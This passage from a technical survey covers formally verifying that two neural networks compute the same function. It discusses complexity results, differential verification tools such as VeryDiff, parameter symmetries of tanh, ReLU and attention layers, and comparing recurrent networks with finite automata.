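When x is zero or more, f(x) = x and g(x) = 1.1x, so they differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. When x is negative, both equal −x. The networks are therefore ε-equivalent for ε = 0.1, but they are not strictly equivalent because f(1) = 1 and g(1) = 1.1.

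The four ReLU units in this example have 16 combinations of cases, but most are impossible, since x and −x cannot both be positive. A set of n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, so two networks with 20 units each can have about a trillion. Solvers reduce the number of combinations by calculating bounds on each unit's input. If the bounds show that the input is never negative, or never positive, anywhere in the region, the unit is stable and needs only one case. More units are stable when the region is smaller.

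In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues pass the whole input region through the first network at once. Whenever a unit could be active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others, they split the region in two. They then pass each piece through the second network, splitting it further where needed, until both networks are linear on every piece. With exact splits, the method took 54,390 seconds on nine pairs of networks.

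They saved most of that time by approximating. For an unsettled unit, the program can use a simple shape that contains all the unit's possible outputs, and cut only if the resulting bound is too loose to prove equivalence. Their best version took 1,553 seconds. A hypothetical version, given in advance how far to cut each branch, would have taken 635 seconds.

Some of the nine pairs came from ACAS Xu, a family of networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters that advise pilots on how to avoid collisions. The new program proved ε-equivalence with ε = 0.05 for two retrained copies of such networks, taking about three minutes for one and five and a half for the other. An older program, which hands the whole problem to a general optimiser, did not finish either proof within three hours. On networks that take 64-pixel images of digits as input, the older program was faster in four cases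 out of five. Both programs also searched for counterexamples in 900 regions that each contained one, with two minutes allowed per region. The new program found 890, and the older one found at most 315.

### Why both problems are coNP-complete

Membership in coNP requires every "no" answer to have a short proof. A counterexample would prove the answer, but its coordinates might take a very large number of digits to write down. The 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues avoids this problem with a method from Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange. The proof instead lists the case that each ReLU unit is in, with one entry per unit, and a few linear programmes then check whether those cases contain a counterexample.

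To show that equivalence is among the hardest problems in coNP, one turns logical formulas into networks. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true is a standard hard problem, even if the formula only joins clauses of the form "a or b or c", in which any of the three may be negated. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU units can compute these formulas:

not a = 1 − a

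a or b or c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when all of them are true.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, and a network also accepts numbers in between. Setting a, b and c to 1/3 would satisfy the clause "a or b or c" without making any of them true. The construction therefore includes the test

t − a + ReLU(2a − 1)

for each input a between 0 and 1, where t is a small positive number. The result is positive only if a is within t of 0 or 1. If t is small enough, an input can pass all these tests and satisfy every clause only if rounding it gives a true assignment. Deciding whether any input of a network meets a list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is therefore as hard as the problem about formulas.

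The hardness proofs for equivalence build on this constraint problem. Let v be the largest amount by which an input violates any constraint, so that v is negative if the input meets every constraint with some margin. ReLU units can compute v because the larger of two numbers a and b is a + ReLU(b − a).

For ε-equivalence, Teuber and colleagues showed in 2021 that it is enough to compare a network N with a copy that adds ε − v, limited to between 0 and 2ε, to its output. The added amount is at least ε exactly when v is zero or less, which means that the input meets every constraint. Their proof counts a difference of exactly ε as a violation, so the two networks fail to be ε-equivalent exactly when some input meets every constraint. A fast test for ε-equivalence would therefore also solve the constraint problem quickly.

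The 2024 proof for top-1 equivalence uses two networks with two answers each. One always scores answer 1 higher. The other gives answer 1 the score v and answer 2 the score −v, so it scores answer 2 higher exactly when v is negative. A tie at v = 0 does not count as a disagreement, so Teuber and colleagues first had to prove that the constraint problem is equally hard when every constraint is a strict inequality.

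Strict equivalence is no easier. A network that outputs ReLU(−v) differs from one that always outputs zero exactly when some input makes v negative.

### Tracking the difference

A program can avoid many cuts if it starts with good bounds on how far apart the networks can be. Bounding each network separately gives loose bounds. In the example above, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so f lies between 0 and 2 and g between 0 and 2.1. From these ranges alone, g − f could be anything from −2 to 2.1. The lower end would require f to be 2 and g to be 0 on the same input, which never happens, but the separate ranges don't show which outputs come from the same input.

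Differential verification, which Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead bounds the difference between the networks layer by layer. Suppose that the values x in f and y in g enter layers with weights V and W. Leaving out the added constants, the difference after this step is

Wy − Vx = W(y − x) + (W − V)x

The term W(y − x) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (W − V)x adds the difference caused by the changed weights. ReLU units cannot make a difference larger, because ReLU(b) − ReLU(a) always lies between 0 and b − a.

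In the example, both networks feed x and −x into their ReLU units, so they differ only in the last layer. That difference makes g − f equal to 0.1·ReLU(x), which ranges from 0 to 0.1. The program finds this exact range without splitting into cases.

VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues' program from the 2024 paper, uses zonotopes for these ranges. A zonotope represents each number as a constant plus a weighted sum of symbols that range from −1 to 1. Numbers that depend on the same input share symbols, which preserves some information about how they vary together. Separate zonotopes for f and g would narrow the range of g − f to between −1.05 and 1.1, and tracking the difference would narrow it to between −0.05 and 0.1. The lower bound of −0.05 is below zero because the zonotope for ReLU(x) contains some negative values. If the bounds are too wide for a proof, VeryDiff halves the input box and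 tries each half.

The method requires the networks to have the same number of layers, and it works best when their weights are similar. In the 2021 experiments, an early differential program quickly verified networks whose weights had changed by about 0.0001 on average. It was much slower when retraining had changed them by about 0.5, and it timed out for small values of ε.

### Top-1 equivalence and confidence

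Tight bounds on the difference usually don't help prove top-1 equivalence, as a classifier with two answers shows. Suppose that answer 1's lead over answer 2 is never more than 0.1 smaller in g than in f. Top-1 equivalence requires g's lead to be zero or more whenever f's is. But if f's lead is 0, the bound only guarantees that g's lead is at least −0.1, so g might choose answer 2. A bound of 0.001 would leave the same problem. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every form of differential verification, whatever shapes it uses for its bounds.

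They propose a weaker property that avoids the problem. Many classifiers convert their scores z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that sum to 1, using the softmax function:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The result for each answer serves as the network's confidence in it. A network g is δ-top-1 equivalent to f if it chooses the same answer as f on every input for which f's confidence is at least δ. On such an input, f's chosen answer leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If g's lead for that answer is never more than 0.1 smaller than f's, it is still at least about 2.1, so g chooses the same answer and the proof succeeds.

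VeryDiff checks this condition on the lead instead of calculating the confidence exactly. With two possible answers, the lead and confidence conditions are equivalent. With five answers and δ = 0.9, a network can meet the lead condition with a confidence of only 69%, so VeryDiff has to prove agreement on more inputs than the definition requires. Its proofs are still valid, but a counterexample may be an input on which the definition allows the networks to disagree.

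The property also depends on how well f's confidence reflects its accuracy. Its guarantee covers only the inputs on which f is confident enough, and these may be few.

### What VeryDiff proved

The evaluation compared VeryDiff with several other programs, including α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. A general verifier can compare two networks if someone first joins them into one network that outputs the difference. The tests covered three main groups of networks:

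- ACAS Xu networks, compared with copies that had lost 5 to 30% of their units.
- Networks that read images of digits with 784 pixels. The smallest had two hidden layers of 100 units and the largest had three of 1,024, or about 2.9 million weights. One set of copies had lost 5% of their units. For another set, the researchers removed 21% or 51% of the weights and retrained the networks.
- Networks that sort particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, into five types for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These had 16 inputs and 40 to 160 hidden units. The researchers removed 10 to 50% of the units and retrained the networks.

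Each query in the table covers one pair of networks, one input region and one property. The proof counts are for VeryDiff with and without tracking the difference between the two networks.

| Networks | Property | Queries | Proved with tracking | Proved without tracking | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| Digits, units removed | ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
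| Digits, retrained | ε = 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 106 | – |
| Digits, units removed | Top-1 | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | – |
| Digits, retrained | Top-1 | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 | – |
| Particle jets | δ-top-1 | 1,600 | 77 | 73 | 18 |

Tracking the difference helped greatly with ε-equivalence on the digit networks, which have many inputs. It slightly reduced the number of top-1 equivalence proofs, because the extra calculation took time that the program could have used to cut the input region into smaller boxes.

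The input regions for the digit networks were small. They surrounded 100 reference images, and either every pixel could change by 3 to 6 grey levels or 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value. A proof for one of these regions does not apply to images outside it. The boxes for the particle-jet networks were much larger, at up to three standard deviations in every input.

On the particle-jet networks, VeryDiff certified 77 queries, 327% more than the 18 that α,β-CROWN certified. On the queries that both programs solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324. Both ran on a single processor thread, but α,β-CROWN was designed to use graphics processors as well, and the gap might be smaller on that hardware.

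There were few proofs partly because most of the claims were false. VeryDiff found real counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 particle-jet queries, so at most 173 could be true. Many proofs also required very high confidence. α,β-CROWN obtained guarantees for only ten of the forty compressed networks, and for three of those VeryDiff only matched α,β-CROWN's threshold of δ = 0.9999999. A guarantee with such a high threshold may cover very few inputs.

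With tracking, VeryDiff took five minutes to prove 0.9-top-1 equivalence for a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. Without tracking, it had covered only 19% of the input region when it ran out of time after ten minutes. Tracking helped less for networks with four hidden layers, and as the weights of the two networks moved further apart.

According to Teuber and colleagues, no existing equivalence checker has a sound argument that its results hold under floating-point rounding. Rounding error is unlikely to matter for a tolerance of ε = 1, but it could matter for strict equivalence or when two answers are nearly tied.

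### Bisimulation between neurons

Bisimulation can prove equivalence without searching through cases. In 2021, Pavithra Prabhakar applied it to feedforward networks by pairing neurons within a layer instead of the states of a machine. Two neurons can belong to the same group if they have the same activation function and the same added constant, and if the total weight from each group in the previous layer is the same for both. Neurons in a group then always have the same value, so one neuron can replace them all if their outgoing weights are added together. Checking one layer at a time is enough, just as checking one time step at a time is enough for state machines.

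For example, suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(2x + 1). In the next layer, neuron A multiplies their values by 3 and 4, and neuron B multiplies them by 5 and 2. The multipliers add up to 7 for each neuron. If A and B also have the same constant and activation function, they always have the same value, and we can merge them as well.

Trained networks rarely contain neurons that match exactly, so Prabhakar also allowed weights and constants to differ by up to a tolerance δ (unrelated to the confidence threshold above). The merged network then only approximates the original. Suppose a network outputs 3·ReLU(2x + 1) + 4·ReLU(2.1x + 1) for x between −1 and 1. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(2x + 1). The two original neurons differ by at most 0.1, and the second has an outgoing weight of 4, so the error is at most 0.4. In a deeper network, the weights of later layers could multiply the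 error again, as in the bounds for state-space networks.

In 2022 Weiming Xiang and Zhongzhu Shao measured the error of a compressed network more directly. They joined the original and compressed networks into one that outputs their difference, then used reachability analysis to calculate a set containing every difference that a given region of inputs can produce. The largest difference in this set bounds the error. They applied the method to ACAS Xu networks to speed up safety checks. If every output of the compressed network is farther from the unsafe outputs than the error bound, the original network is safe too.

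If the neurons of two networks match, the networks are equivalent, but equivalent networks don't always have matching neurons. Equivalent deterministic state machines, by contrast, always have a bisimulation. The two networks that compute the larger of two numbers are strictly equivalent, but none of their hidden neurons match. One computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁). Neither network has neurons that can be merged, so merging doesn't make them identical.

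### The verification competition

Most work on proving properties of neural networks concerns single networks. A typical task is to show that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. Researchers have compared their programs on such tasks in a yearly competition since 2020. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first among seven ranked programs, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A program earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

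One of the 25 sets of tasks is similar to checking ε-equivalence between a network and a much simpler system. The network steers a taxiing aircraft, and linear models approximate it in different parts of the input region. The programs had to decide whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of the linear model in each part. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs.

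The number of inputs matters as much as the number of parameters, as the range of competition tasks suggests:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image classification with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Image classification with VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

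These figures describe the tasks that the organisers set, and a program may have solved only some of the queries in each task. The VGGNet16 queries ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. The transformers had two or three layers with three attention heads each. Because transformers are hard to verify, the team that proposed them kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one usual operation with a simpler one. The transformers correctly classified only about 60% of unaltered images. Each transformer query allowed every colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

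### Why these methods do not reach language models

A language model with 7 billion weights is about 100,000 times as large as the transformers in the competition. A proof may still be possible at that size, since a very small input region may leave few ReLU units unsettled. But language models also contain operations that have no finite list of linear cases. In a transformer, the attention step multiplies calculated numbers by each other and applies the softmax function, so fixing the case of every ReLU unit would not make the model linear. General verifiers can still bound these operations approximately, but the bounds tend to widen from layer to layer, and a language model may have dozens of layers.

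The input regions are also unsuitable for language models. A box around an image contains many similar images that a camera might produce. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, and a small box around these lists usually contains no other text, so a proof about the box would cover almost no other prompts. A box large enough to contain every token would make the bounds too loose to be useful. Checking every text individually is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens. For transformers that accept texts of any length, deciding equivalence can be harder still.

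A faster solver would not remove every obstacle, because the two networks often do not give the same answer on every input. Pruning changed the answers of small particle-jet networks for at least one input in most of the regions tested, even when the original network was confident. Quantisation changes weights throughout a language model, and with so many possible texts, it would be surprising if the most probable next token never changed. Developers therefore usually compare a quantised model with its original on a sample of texts, which can show how often the two differ but cannot prove that they agree on every text.

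## Different weights that compute the same function

Two networks with the same design and the same weights compute the same function, but networks with different weights can too, as the two networks for the larger of two numbers show. Mathematicians call a change of weights that leaves the function unchanged a symmetry. If we knew every symmetry of a type of network, we could decide whether two networks are equivalent by checking whether a symmetry turns the first set of weights into the second. We would not need to consider any inputs, which would help because checking two networks on every input is slow. This method works for minimal linear systems, because a change of coordinates connects any two that behave alike.

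### Networks of tanh units

The earliest results concern tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A network with one hidden layer of n tanh units and a single output computes

f(x) = c₀ + c₁ tanh(a₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙ tanh(aₙ·x + bₙ)

where aᵢ stands for the incoming weights of unit i, bᵢ for its constant and cᵢ for its outgoing weight. We can list the units in any order without changing the function. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can also reverse the signs of aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together.

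Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that these networks have no other symmetries if none of their units is redundant. A unit is redundant if its outgoing weight is zero, if its incoming weights are all zero (so it only adds a constant), or if another unit has the same incoming weights and bias, possibly with all signs reversed. When the signs match, only the sum of the two units' outgoing weights affects the output, so 3 tanh(x) + 4 tanh(x) is the same function as 5 tanh(x) + 2 tanh(x).

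The theorem holds because different tanh units are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them and a constant is zero everywhere only if every multiplier is zero. If f and g are the same function, then f − g is a sum of this kind that is zero everywhere, so each unit of f must cancel against a unit of g. This requires the two units to have the same weights up to sign.

This makes equivalence easy to check for one hidden layer. The check first removes or merges redundant units, then flips signs so that each unit's first non-zero incoming weight is positive, and finally sorts the units by their weights. Two networks are equivalent exactly when their resulting lists match. For example, 3 tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(x) and tanh(−x) − 3 tanh(−2x − 1) give the same list. A layer of ten units has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent versions, but the procedure reduces them all to one,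 much as merging states reduces equivalent machines to the same minimal machine. The result holds for all inputs and would be the same if inputs were restricted to a small box, because tanh networks that agree throughout a box agree everywhere.

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended the result to tanh networks with any number of layers. The theorem requires that no weight or constant is zero, that no two constants in a layer have the same absolute value, and that the ratios between certain weights are not fractions with small denominators. Almost all choices of real numbers meet these conditions, but coarsely quantised weights do not, because they are small whole-number multiples of a common step. A network with such weights may still have no extra symmetries, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

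### Recurrent networks

The control theorists Albertini and Sontag proved a similar result for recurrent networks in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993). For almost all choices of weights, two such networks with the same input-output behavior have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from sign reversals and the order of the units.

A companion paper by the same authors, *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, gives precise conditions. It covers networks of the form

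x′ = σ(Ax + Bu)

y = Cx

where σ applies a function such as tanh to each entry separately. Without σ, this would be a linear system, and any invertible matrix T would give an equivalent version. With σ, only matrices that reorder the state variables and flip their signs will do. Doubling a state variable, for instance, fails because tanh(2x) is not 2 tanh(x).

The theorem assumes that every row of B is non-zero, that no two rows are equal up to sign, and that the network is observable. Observability is easy to test here. Every state variable must affect the output, directly or through other variables, and A and C must not both map the same non-zero state to zero. Deleting the variables that fail the first test does not change the network's behaviour.

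For two networks that meet these conditions, we can determine whether their outputs agree after every input sequence by comparing finitely many weights and the starting states. If these match, pairing each state of one network with its reordered and sign-flipped version in the other also gives a bisimulation. Albertini and Sontag show that observability is necessary too, because an unobservable network has two starting states that do not match but produce the same outputs for every input sequence.

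### Why ReLU networks are harder

A ReLU unit satisfies ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive number c. We can therefore multiply its incoming weights and constant by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function. For example, 3·ReLU(2x + 1), 6·ReLU(x + 0.5) and 1.5·ReLU(4x + 2) are the same function. This gives each ReLU unit a continuum of equivalent versions, compared with two for a tanh unit.

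This continuum is easy to deal with. Starting from the first layer, we can rescale each unit so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1, adjust the next layer to compensate, and sort the units as before. If two networks then have the same weights, they are equivalent on every input. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, meaning symmetries other than reordering and rescaling, and these are harder to deal with.

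Even one hidden layer can have them. Take the functions

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the difference f − g is x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂), which is zero. No positive rescaling turns a unit of f into a unit of g, and neither network has a redundant unit. This example requires the incoming weights to add up to exactly zero, which almost never happens with random weights.

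In deeper networks, hidden symmetries need no such coincidence. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which they arise:

- A unit may never become active. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a unit in the next layer whose incoming weights and constant are all negative always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two connected units may never be active on the same input, in which case the weight between them may not matter. For example, ReLU(ReLU(−x) − w·ReLU(x) − 1) equals ReLU(−x − 1) for every w of zero or more.
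- A later unit may output zero throughout a region and so hide what earlier layers computed there.
- The values that reach a layer may all lie on a flat surface with fewer dimensions than the layer has inputs. A unit's weights can then change in ways that make no difference on that surface.

Ruling out hidden symmetries directly is impractical, so Grigsby and colleagues estimated a network's functional dimension, the number of independent ways tiny changes to the weights can alter its function. A value below the maximum indicates a continuous hidden symmetry. They drew 5,000 random sets of weights for each design, with the input and all hidden layers equally wide. With three hidden layers, 25% of the networks of width 5 and 66% of those of width 15 reached the maximum. With five hidden layers, 1% of the networks of width 5 and 5% of those of width 15 did. The estimated dimension can be too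 low but never too high, and the networks were untrained. A network at the maximum may still have isolated equivalents, like f and g above.

### When a ReLU network's function determines its weights

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet along folds. If the network has two inputs, each unit in the first layer makes a fold along a straight line. A second-layer unit's fold can bend where it crosses a first-layer fold, and the bend depends on the weight between the two units. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this geometry to recover a network's weights from its function.

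According to Grigsby and colleagues' theorem, a network has no hidden symmetries if its folds cross without special coincidences, every fold is visible in the final function, and the folds of any two units in neighbouring layers meet somewhere.

Other theorems concern whole designs rather than particular networks. In 2020 Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output and, except for the output layer, have at least two units each. They proved that for every such design there is a set of weights, with positive volume, that can be recovered from the function up to reordering and rescaling. Their comparison excludes certain exceptional weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) removed this restriction and extended the result to every design with at least two inputs and at least two units in each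 hidden layer.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that a given trained network has them. Grillo and Montúfar also found positive-volume sets of weights for which no unit can be removed, yet the weights can vary continuously without changing the function. Removing redundant units is therefore not enough to settle the question for deep ReLU networks, although it was enough for tanh networks with one hidden layer.

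*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) claims a complete set of symmetries for ReLU networks. Some of these symmetries span three or more layers and involve large parts of a network. If the set is complete, some series of these changes connects any two equivalent networks, but one still has to find that series. Deciding strict equivalence on a box of inputs remains coNP-complete, so there is unlikely to be a fast way to find the series for every pair.

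### Symmetries of attention

An attention layer in a transformer consists of several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the list of numbers x for each token by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score between positions m and n is the product of the query at m and the key at n:

score = (xₘ W_Q)(xₙ W_K)ᵀ = xₘ W_Q W_Kᵀ xₙᵀ

Softmax turns the scores at position m into weights. The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O.

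The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. We can therefore replace W_Q with W_Q S and W_K with W_K(S⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible matrix S, because S and S⁻¹ cancel. Likewise, we can replace the value matrix W_V with W_V T and the output matrix W_O with T⁻¹W_O for any invertible matrix T. Reordering the heads also leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the layer adds up their results.

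Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that a single attention layer has no other symmetries under two main assumptions. The products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O must have the highest rank that the head size allows, and no two heads in a layer may have the same W_Q W_Kᵀ. Randomly chosen weights almost always satisfy both. One can therefore compare two such layers by computing both products for each head and checking whether the two layers' lists of product pairs match in some order.

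The theorem is for layers without added constants, and these constants can bring further freedom. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change the output of softmax. In a layer without rotary encoding, adding the same constant vector to every key changes all the scores at a position by the same amount, so this vector could take any value without changing what the layer computes.

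### How rotary position encoding narrows the choice

The formula above does not take word order into account. Some models solve this by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the tokens before attention, which leaves the symmetries as they were. Many recent language models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score becomes

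score = xₘ W_Q R W_Kᵀ xₙᵀ

where the rotation R depends on the distance between m and n. Now S and S⁻¹ cancel only if S can move past R.

If one pair of coordinates has query (1, 0) and key (0, 1), a relative rotation of 90 degrees turns the key into (−1, 0), so the score is −1. Without rotation, we could double the first coordinate of every query and halve the first coordinate of every key, and every score would stay the same. With the rotation, the same change makes the query (2, 0) but leaves this key unchanged, so the score becomes −2. Doubling both coordinates of the query and halving both coordinates of the key still preserves the score.

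In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved that, under similar assumptions, S may only rotate and scale each pair. In a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves S with 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The choice of T is unaffected. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), S has more freedom if some pairs rotate at the same speed.

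The theorem covers attention in which every position can use every other. Language models usually hide later tokens from earlier positions. The same symmetries still apply to these models, but the theorem does not rule out additional ones.

Another common design, grouped-query attention, lets several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that all heads in a group must then use the same S and the same T.

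### Whole transformers

A transformer also has symmetries outside attention. In the feedforward layers of Llama-style models, each unit computes two numbers and multiplies them. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling the weights that produce one of these numbers, and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by the same factor, leaves the function unchanged. Other symmetries connect all the layers. In 2025 Alexander Theus and colleagues described how to rotate the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Adjusting every layer's matrices to compensate keeps the function the same but changes nearly every stored weight. This works directly only for models that normalise with RMSNorm.

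Tran, Bui and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a partial result for the final layer. It shows that, under certain assumptions, if two models are equivalent, multiplying one model's final internal vector by an invertible matrix and adding a constant gives the other's.

The 2026 paper by Tran and colleagues also tested a method for aligning attention layers. They trained copies of part or all of a model from different random starting weights, aligned pairs of copies, and tested models whose weights lay between the two. Without alignment, these in-between models make more errors than the copies themselves. In six-layer models with a retrained first attention layer, reordering the heads left most of this extra error. Also choosing S and T for each head reduced it to between 7 and 12% of its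 original size. When they retrained whole models on large datasets, no alignment they tried gave good in-between models. They leave open whether a good alignment exists, because some symmetries may be unknown and there is generally no way to certify that a search has found the best match.

### What a match proves

Comparing weights works best when someone has deliberately rewritten a model. An engineer who reorders the heads or applies a known S can prove each step with a line of algebra, then check the stored matrices. In exact arithmetic, this proves that the two models are equivalent on every text, even if they have billions of weights. Rounding may still cause small differences when the rewritten model runs.

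The method rarely helps with models that have been quantised or trained further, because such changes are not usually symmetries. A failed match proves that two models compute different functions only if a theorem covers both of them, as Sussmann's does for tanh networks without redundant units. Without such a theorem, redundant units or an untried symmetry could explain the failure. An input on which the models' outputs differ would prove that they compute different functions.

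## A trained sequence network and a small finite automaton

Matching weights can prove two networks equivalent only if their designs correspond. A finite automaton has no weights, so comparing it with a recurrent network means comparing their states or outputs. The comparison is useful because people can check a small automaton by hand. If a network trained to recognise valid email addresses were equivalent to such an automaton, anything proved about which strings the automaton accepts would also hold for the network.

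### Recurrent networks with unlimited precision

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program if its units store numbers with unlimited precision. A single unit can hold a stack of bits as a fraction in base 4, where the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To add a bit, the network divides the number by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. To read the top bit of a stack stored as s, it computes 4s − 2 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Two such stacks and a finite set of control states can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

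Marzouk and de la Higuera's *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses this construction to prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent ReLU network is equivalent to a finite automaton. Both systems in the proof are language models, which assign a probability to each possible next letter and to stopping. The automaton has one state and one letter, *a*. At each step it either outputs an *a* or stops, each with probability 1/2.

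The network simulates a program, and one of its units stays at 0 until the program halts, then becomes 1. While the unit is at 0, the network, like the automaton, gives probability 1/2 to each option, but when the unit becomes 1, the probability of another *a* rises to 2/3. The network is therefore equivalent to the automaton exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So no algorithm can compute a distance between networks and automata that is zero only for equivalent pairs.

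An algorithm can answer the weaker question of whether any string's probability differs by more than c between the two systems, provided that the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1 in each. It lists strings one by one, comparing their two probabilities, until the listed strings have a total probability of at least 1 − c in each system. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most c in both, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. The result is of little use for long texts, because a text of a hundred letters usually has a tiny probability in both systems. The systems could therefore predict completely different next letters without any string's probability differing by more than c.

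Deciding whether the network and the automaton are equivalent is hard even if we consider only strings up to a given length. Marzouk and de la Higuera showed that it is at least as hard as the problem about logical formulas used in the hardness proofs for feedforward networks. Their proof uses a network that has only two units and ignores which letters came before, so the difficulty comes from the automaton. Limiting the network's precision therefore doesn't make the problem easy.

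### Counting the states at fixed precision

Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a recurrent network with D units of k bits each is then a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. The merging procedure therefore always finishes, so equivalence with another finite automaton is decidable.

But with 1,000 units of 16 bits each, the number of states is 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁶. No computer could list them, and an experimenter relying on Moore's bound would need input sequences about that long. This is only an upper limit, since a network that has learned parity perfectly behaves like a two-state machine, however many units it has. To prove this, one would need a bisimulation like the one for the counting machine.

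### Two automata with known probabilities

If both systems are explicit probabilistic automata, a fast test exists. Wen-Guey Tzeng published one in 1992 whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of states. The idea is close to the test for linear systems. Let the row η hold the probability of starting in each state, and let the matrix T(x) hold the probability of writing x while moving from one state to another. If the column F holds the probability of stopping in each state, a string has probability

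p(x₁x₂…xₙ) = η T(x₁) T(x₂) … T(xₙ) F

For automata with n₁ and n₂ states, the two rows reached after a string, placed side by side, form a list of n₁ + n₂ numbers. The difference between the string's two probabilities is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the same weights for every string. The test starts with the empty string and extends each string it has kept by one letter at a time. It keeps an extension only if the extension's list is not a weighted sum of the lists already kept, so it keeps at most n₁ + n₂ strings. If the two probabilities agree on every kept string, they agree on all strings. Otherwise, the test has found a counterexample. For two ten-state automata with two letters, it examines at most 41 strings.

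Nondeterministic automata without probabilities are harder to compare. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), their equivalence problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Some researchers therefore want to replace a network with an automaton and do the exact checks on the automaton. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes doing this for language models with weighted automata, which generalise finite and probabilistic automata. The checks would apply to the network only as far as the automaton matches it.

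### Learning an automaton with queries

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton from two kinds of queries about a target that accepts some sequences and rejects others. A membership query tests whether the target accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the target and, if it is not, returns a counterexample.

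L* records the answers in a table. Each row stands for a sequence, and each column for a suffix to add to it. L* treats rows with the same entries as one state until a new suffix gives them different entries. The table is thus a finite sample of the residual behaviours that define the minimal machine.

Suppose the target accepts a sequence of 1s if its length is a multiple of three. With only the empty suffix, L* records that the target accepts the empty sequence and rejects 1 and 11. It proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only the empty sequence. The counterexample 111 shows this is wrong, so L* adds the suffix 1 and fills in a new column.

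| Sequence | Accepted as it is | Accepted after another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |
| 111 | yes | no |

The rows for 1 and 11 now differ, and the row for 111 matches the one for the empty sequence. L* proposes a three-state automaton, which is correct.

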